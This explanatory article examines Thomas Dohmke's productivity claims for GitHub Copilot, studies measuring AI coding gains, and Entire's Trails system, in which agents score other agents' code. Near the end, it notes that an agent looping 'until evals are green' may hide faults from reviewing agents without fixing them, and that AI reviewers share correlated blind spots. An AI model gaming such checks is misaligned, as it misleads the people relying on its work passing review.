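Thirty percent of 45 million is 13.5 million, not 15 million, and $8.4 trillion divided by 85.2 million is about $98,600. Multiplying the two results gives $1.33 trillion, 11 percent less than the headline figure. That figure is also a maximum in the calculation ("as much as" $1.5 trillion) but a minimum in the summary ("over" $1.5 trillion).

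A rounding error of that size would not matter much in a forecast this loose. The estimate depends mainly on its first input, which began as an acceptance rate. In the calculation, the authors describe it as Copilot "contributing approximately 30% of code", and in the next step they treat it as a 30 percent gain in productivity. If the true gain were 7 percent, as in the example of the eight-hour day, the same calculation would give about $310 billion. It also assumes that all 45 million developers use the tools and that there is demand for everything they produce. The authors called their estimate conservative, but had no measurement that could support that.

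### Tests on real work

Better evidence came from three companies that gave Copilot to some of their developers before others. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, combined data on 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed large manufacturer. Developers with Copilot completed 26 percent more tasks. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, which implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 6 to 46 percent.

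This result is the best support for Dohmke's general claim that Copilot helped, and it comes from real jobs, but it falls well short of halving the time. According to MIT Sloan, the companies designed and ran the experiments and the academics analysed the results. Two of the six authors worked for Microsoft. The gain also differed greatly between developers. According to a passage from the study quoted in the blog post *MSFT Accenture and F100 SWE walk into a bar*, Copilot significantly raised output for recent hires and junior staff, but not for senior developers or those with long tenure.

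A count of completed tasks can mislead, because people can split the same work into more tasks. The research organisation METR avoided this problem in a trial where developers defined each task before being randomly told whether they could use AI for it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which involved 16 developers and 246 tasks. The developers worked on large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. They mostly used Cursor, a rival to Copilot, with Anthropic's Claude models.

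Tasks took 19 percent longer when the developers were allowed to use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 percent.

Becker and colleagues attributed the slowdown partly to how well the developers knew their projects. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had many unwritten rules, which the AI did not pick up. The developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's outputs, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. They therefore lost time despite accepting a substantial share of the outputs, contrary to what the Sea Change calculation assumed.

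The trial also casts doubt on the surveys in Dohmke's February 2023 post, in which 90 percent of Copilot users said they finished tasks faster. People are poor judges of how much faster AI makes them, but they don't always overestimate it. The freelancers in the 2022 experiment underestimated the time Copilot saved them, guessing 35 percent.

The two experiments are compatible. A freelancer building a toy server from scratch writes a lot of standard code, and it matters little if that code is clumsy. A maintainer who knows a project intimately may need to change only a few lines, and explaining the change to an AI can take longer than making it. Tool quality cannot explain the gap, because the 2025 developers had much better tools than the 2022 freelancers. But the 2025 study had only sixteen developers, and the researchers warned that their result might not hold for unfamiliar code, new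 projects or later models.

### What changed by 2026

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. By then, many of them were using coding agents. METR (2026) reported that AI cut the original developers' time by 18 percent and the new developers' time by 4 percent. Both confidence intervals include zero, and the interval for the original developers runs from a 38 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase.

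These numbers probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and the pay had fallen from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One participant avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. Others ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but says its data are only very weak evidence of how much. The slowdown found in 2025 is now out of date, as is the result for the toy server.

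Larger datasets suggest that AI has increased the amount of code much more than the amount of finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers. Code completion raised the number of commits (individual changes saved to a project) by 40 percent, and the cumulative increase reached 140 percent with interactive agents and 180 percent with autonomous ones. The gains shrank sharply at each later step towards the final product. The study was not a randomised trial, so some developers may have adopted agents just as they were getting busier, but that would not explain why the gains shrank.

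Much of the gain may be lost to reviewing and fixing code. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells software for monitoring engineering teams. Individual gains had lasted into May 2026, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had grown several times faster. The data come from a vendor, and the review is not fully reliable, since it appears to misread the 18 percent saving in METR's second trial as another slowdown. Still, the pattern fits the findings of Demirer and colleagues. The earlier studies provide little evidence on code quality. Peng and colleagues did not measure it, and Becker and colleagues found similar quality with and without AI, but on projects with unusually strict reviewers.

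### Dohmke's forecasts

In the 2024 Sequoia Capital podcast, Dohmke predicted that AI would pass 50 percent in 2025 on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real problems in open-source projects. Leading models were above that level on the test's most widely used version by early 2025, so his date was either right or slightly late. He predicted 90 percent in 2028, then immediately called that too pessimistic. The podcast's written summary describes these scores as the share of all software engineering tasks that agents could handle, a much bigger claim than he made.

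The GDP forecast is for 2030, and even then nobody will be able to check it directly, because no statistics measure "effective developers."

Dohmke's best-known forecast was that Copilot would write 80 percent of code within five years, by June 2027. Its share had reached only about half by 2024, so code completion alone was not on course to reach 80 percent. That figure now looks easy to reach for a programmer who hands most of the work to agents, but agents have also made the original measure obsolete, because it counted what Copilot added to a file while someone typed, and an agent can write the entire file.

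Nobody has published a good replacement. METR put the share of GitHub commits written by Claude Code, a single agent, at about 4 percent in February 2026. Agents were starting 40 percent of GitHub's pull requests by October, but pull requests are proposed changes, and not all are accepted. The only figure for production code comes from a short blog post, jasonmoon-dev.pages.dev's *METR Redesigns Its AI Productivity Study* (2026), which put AI's share at 26.9 percent early in the year. That is weak evidence, and the share has probably risen since. If the figure is roughly right, AI's share of software as a whole was still far below Dohmke's 80 percent at the start of 2026, though many individual developers may have already passed it.

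## Coding agents, programming jobs and who checks the code

As AI wrote more of the code, Dohmke described a programmer's work less as writing it and more as deciding what to build and checking the result. GitHub's products changed in the same direction, and each new one required a human decision at a later point.

### Where GitHub's agents stopped for a person

Dohmke announced Copilot Workspace in April 2024. GitHub (2024) presented it as a way for any developer to get from an idea to working software in natural language. A programmer described a task and Workspace drafted a plan. *Coding Assistance Start to Finish*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that users could edit the plan before telling Workspace to carry it out, then edit and test the code before sending it to GitHub as a pull request. In the announcement, which Thurrott's *GitHub Announces Copilot Workspace*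 quotes, Dohmke promised developers "full control over every step of the process". Early users found that Workspace handled simple, well-defined problems best, was slower than ordinary coding assistants, and did not let them easily undo an early choice.

Agent mode followed in February 2025 and worked inside the programmer's editor. It could find and fix its own mistakes, and it took on necessary steps that the programmer had not mentioned. The Decoder's *GitHub Copilot's "Agent Mode" and "Project Padawan" preview autonomous AI coding* reports that it ran terminal commands only after the programmer agreed. Such commands can install software or delete files, so the programmer now approved risky actions instead of a plan.

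GitHub also previewed Project Padawan, which would let developers assign a task to Copilot and come back later to review the work, according to DEVOPSdigest's *GitHub Copilot Introduces Agent Mode and Next Edit Suggestions*. This became the background coding agent in May 2025. It had its own computing environment, and GitHub showed it revising its work after someone left a comment. Dohmke recommended it for "time-consuming but boring tasks" in a post quoted by The Letter Two's *The New GitHub Copilot Agent Doesn’t Just Help You Code* (2025). People now made their main decision at the end, when they accepted or rejected a finished pull request.

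A programmer who checks the code only at the end does not have to watch the agent work. But the reviewer has not seen the agent's earlier mistakes, and may have to work out from the code alone why it made a particular choice. Dohmke's later company sells a remedy for this problem.

### "Developers, Reinvented"

In August 2025, shortly before announcing he was leaving GitHub, Dohmke published an essay, *Developers, Reinvented*. It drew on interviews with 22 developers who already used AI heavily, and described four stages they had gone through. Sceptics tried AI now and then and gave up quickly when it made mistakes. Explorers used it for small jobs such as debugging. Collaborators worked through larger tasks with it, correcting it as they went. Strategists planned the work and divided it among several agents.

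By the last stage, these developers spent less time writing code than delegating and verifying. They gave an agent enough background and a clear enough goal to do the job, then checked that it had done it. Dohmke concluded that programmers would still need to know the fundamentals of computing and system design, understand the product and judge quality. He wanted teachers to spend less time on memorised syntax and more on breaking down problems and criticising AI's solutions.

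The most famous line in Dohmke's essay came from one of the 22 developers. Buteau's *Lessons from Thomas Dohmke* lists a slightly different version, "Either embrace AI or get out of this career", among Dohmke's own sayings, and many others have made the same mistake. Dohmke presumably thought the remark worth hearing, since he printed it, but his own message was milder. He said that the job would change and people could adapt.

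Another passage is hard to reconcile with his earlier claims about Copilot. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted Dohmke's observation that the interviewees "rarely mentioned 'time saved' as the core benefit" and talked instead about "increasing ambition". Dohmke proposed that the industry change how it measures success accordingly. He had a point, because a developer who builds something she would otherwise never have attempted has saved no time. But researchers can test claims about time saved, as METR did in its trial, while there is no agreed way to measure ambition. The change suited GitHub, whose best-known figure came from one small experiment.

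A bigger problem is that the interviewees were heavy users, so the sample excluded people who had tried AI seriously and gone back to working by hand. If 100 sceptics tried the tools, 22 became strategists and 78 stopped, interviews with the 22 would show the same progression from doubt to mastery as interviews with 22 people from a group in which all 100 became strategists. The essay usefully describes how enthusiasts work, but it cannot show that most programmers will follow them, or that those who don't will lose their careers.

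### Jobs and hiring

Dohmke sought to reassure people about jobs by citing a US Bureau of Labor Statistics projection that the number of software developers would grow by 18 percent from 2023 to 2033. Later that month, the Bureau projected growth of about 16 percent for 2024 to 2034, still roughly five times the growth it expected across all occupations.

But the essay's figure is a projection for the whole occupation, which can grow for a decade while fewer people get a first job. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found in American payroll records that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20 percent between late 2022 and July 2025, while employment of older developers held up much better. AI may not explain the whole fall, because technology companies had also hired too many people during the pandemic and faced higher interest rates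 afterwards.

Dohmke thinks companies should keep hiring developers. In *Why now is the BEST time to be a developer*, podcast host Silicon Valley Girl's summary of their conversation, he argues that if one developer becomes ten times faster, ten developers can deliver a hundred times more. According to the summary, smart companies are hiring more developers instead of replacing them.

The hundredfold figure compares ten fast developers with one slow one. The same ten people produce only ten times as much as they did before. Whether a company then hires depends on how much software it wants. If it wants twice as much as before, two of the ten developers can write it. According to the summary, Dohmke also thinks the total amount of software is growing tenfold, but if developers are ten times faster as well, the world needs the same number of them as before. His conclusion follows only if demand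 grows faster than productivity, which he assumed. That may happen, since cheaper software makes many small projects worth doing.

He had a better argument for keeping beginners, since future senior engineers can only come from today's juniors. It is unclear how much weight he gave it, though he defended GitHub's hiring of junior engineers in a June 2025 interview, Metacast's *The present, past and future of GitHub* (2025). The difficulty is that a firm that trains nobody can still hire people its competitors trained. If most firms do this, there will eventually be too few people who can verify what agents produce.

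### Should people still learn to code?

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, took a different view at a summit in Dubai in February 2024. In remarks published by Nvidia, he said the industry's job was to build computing technology "that nobody has to program", with human language as the programming language. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says kids shouldn't learn to code* reports that he suggested biology, education, manufacturing or farming as better uses of people's time. When asked about it again a month later, he said more modestly that people would not need programming to be successful, according to TechSpot.

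Dohmke told an interviewer in April 2025 that "every kid, every child, should learn coding", according to Slashdot's *You Should Still Learn To Code, Says GitHub CEO*. He wanted schools to teach it alongside physics, geography and literacy. Yet in a TED talk the year before, he had called human language "the only skill that you need to start computer programming", which sounds much like Huang's view.

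The two statements are consistent if "start" has its ordinary meaning. Someone with no training can now describe a website and get one. According to the Silicon Valley Girl summary, people who don't understand the code soon have trouble fixing it or making it work for many users. A beginner can therefore start with English but will need to learn programming if the project grows.

Dohmke and Huang's views are also more compatible than they appear in headlines. Schools teach physics because it helps people understand the world, even though most people succeed without it. If the same is true of coding, Dohmke can be right that children should learn it even if Huang is right that few people will need it at work. They still disagree about whether learning to code is a good use of a young person's limited time. Both had commercial interests, since GitHub earned money from developers' subscriptions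 and Nvidia gains when computers take over work that people used to do.

Better AI weakens Dohmke's case in one respect. Untrained people struggled in 2025 partly because of the limits of the models, and by late 2026 agents could fix many faults that those people could not have fixed themselves. People still need to judge whether an agent has done the right thing, and in July 2026 Dohmke still thought this would become harder. "Software developers will need deeper engineering judgment than ever before," he wrote (Dohmke (2026), in *How Version Control Will Evolve for the Agent Boom*). He did not explain how people would acquire that judgment if agents did the work that earlier programmers had practised on.

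### Entire and the record of what agents did

In February 2026, Entire announced $60 million in initial funding at a $300 million valuation, in a round led by the venture capital firm Felicis. The Information connected the company to a remark by Peter Steinberger, who created the popular AI agent OpenClaw and had said he didn't look at much of its AI-written code. Dohmke said this could soon become normal for most people who develop applications. Six months earlier, he had described verification as one of a developer's two main jobs.

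Entire's first product, Checkpoints, helped people review agents' code by saving a record of each agent's session alongside it, including the prompts, the tools the agent used and the decisions it made. A reviewer who wonders why an agent deleted a function can look up the instruction that led to it, and a later agent can avoid repeating a failed approach. In his July article, Dohmke called session logs "the most important artifact in software development", but a statement quoted that month in The Next Web's *Entire launches a distributed Git network built for AI coding agents* described them as the second most important.

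Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Entire öffnet Forge* that anyone who can read a repository can also read the logs of prompts and answers stored in it, so logs in a public repository are public. Entire removes passwords and similar secrets before saving the logs, but describes this as only a safety net.

In July, Entire opened a preview of its distributed network, with a waiting list and servers in the United States, the European Union and Australia. SiliconANGLE's *Ex-GitHub chief’s Entire opens distributed Git network for the AI agent era* (2026) explains that a team could leave its code on GitHub while its agents read from a nearby copy on Entire, avoiding GitHub's traffic limits. The network made agents faster but did nothing to help people keep up with them. Two features released around the same time were meant to help with that. Entire Blame shows which session and prompt produced a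 line of code, and Entire Review sends a set of changes to several agents for comment.

### How Trails works

On 26 October Entire became a full code host and introduced Trails, its replacement for the pull request. According to Cornelißen, Dohmke's reasoning is that when coding agents and reviewing agents comment on each other's work, a pull request becomes a transcript that only agents read, with nothing useful to the person deciding whether to merge.

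A Trail puts scores at the top instead. Each time someone pushes new code, several agents examine it separately, and each gives a score with reasons. Entire's own teams often use three evaluations, named "Security", "Slop" and "Human Review Required". The page shows the latest scores and the five previous sets, so people can see whether the scores are stabilising. The agents also list individual faults by severity. Entire's *The Git forge for agents* gives the example of a missing access check that would let any signed-in user read other teams' discussions.

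Repository owners then set conditions for merging, which Entire calls gates. They can require that no serious faults remain open, that automated tests pass, or that a person approves. The company says the scores let developers merge without reading every line (Bishop, 2026, *Former GitHub CEO launches rival platform built for AI coding agents*).

This changes verification from what Dohmke described in his essay. A developer using Trails can check other agents' opinions of an agent's work rather than the work itself, which a strategist checked in 2025. With the "Human Review Required" score, an agent also advises whether a person needs to look at all. Dohmke still sees a role for human judgment, and Entire's sample Trail includes an approval from a named colleague, but a team in a hurry can turn that approval setting off.

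### More code than people can read

The best argument for Trails is the amount of code being produced. *Coding Agents Broke Git's Scaling Math. GitHub Is Rebuilding to Keep Up* (Smith, 2026) reports that GitHub recorded 7.38 billion commits in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. *This Week in Source Control* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that merges in Anthropic's main code repository rose from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 a day in September. At 15 minutes each, reviewing 30,000 merges would take 7,500 hours, or a full working day for about 940 people. Anthropic makes coding agents and uses them far more than most companies do, but others have the same problem on a smaller scale. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* describes engineering managers who began saying early in 2026 that review, rather than coding, was holding them up.

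Dohmke's rivals have reached a similar conclusion. In November Anthropic released a test version of Claude Ship, a set of agents that review pull requests on GitHub (Smith (2026), in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*). A team that refuses all AI review must slow its agents down, hire many more reviewers or let people skim the code. A careful agent may well review code better than a person who skims it.

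The risk of merging unread code depends on the software. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) writes that a lone developer with no users can merge code that gets a good score and fix whatever breaks, while a single bad merge by a team maintaining a ten-year-old application might expose customers' data.

### When agents check agents

Several reviewers are much safer than one only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three agents misses 10 percent of serious bugs. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss one bug in a thousand. But if half of each agent's misses are bugs that no current model notices, at least 50 in every thousand will get through, and adding more agents will not catch them.

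Trails' reviewers may make the same mistakes even though they work separately. They run on Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two of the tools that developers also use to write code. Using two companies' models should help somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of diversity across more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had made them. The models were not reviewing code, and neither Cornelißen nor Nesbitt reports how often Trails' reviewers miss the same bug.

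Entire's advice to "let your agents loop until evals are green" creates another risk, because an agent that revises code until it scores well may make a fault harder for the reviewing agents to notice without fixing it. Teams could test for this by planting known bugs and counting how many remain when the loop ends. Automated tests and human approval provide some protection because they don't depend on the reviewing agents' opinions.

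Accountability is harder to measure. A manager who approves a change because of its good scores, without reading it, is responsible for code that she may not be able to explain when something goes wrong. The company is still responsible for its product, as Dohmke argued in Brussels, but it may have nobody who knows enough to prevent the next failure. The programmer Armin Ronacher already saw signs of this in February. People kept telling him that they no longer knew what was in their own code, and he felt that "something is very wrong here" (Ronacher (2026), in *The Final Bottleneck*).

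Dohmke's closest answer is the session log, which he says helps people "understand and verify what was built and why". With Entire Blame, an investigator can trace a faulty line to the prompt behind it. This is an advantage over a pull request alone, but it is most useful after someone has noticed the fault. Reading the logs before every merge would bring back the problem Trails is meant to solve, because agents also produce logs in bulk.

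Review also has purposes that a score does not cover. In *Fragments*, Fowler (2026) agrees with software engineer David Poll that reviewers should mainly ask whether a change belongs in the product. Dohmke would probably agree, since Entire's website leaves "deciding what's worth building" to people. But reviewers often answer Poll's question while reading the code, when they notice that a feature duplicates another or will be hard to maintain.

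Baltes (2026), in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, examined 50 documents from 31 organisations and individuals and found that most had kept the pull request in some form. Only Zed, which makes a code editor, reported using a replacement. The study came out on the day Trails launched, so it was too early to show how Trails performs. The response that organisations most often reported adopting was to restrict who may contribute. Such restrictions are a serious loss for open source, which relies on changes from strangers. Only two of the 50 documents outlined another way for outsiders to contribute, and neither reported that anyone had adopted it.
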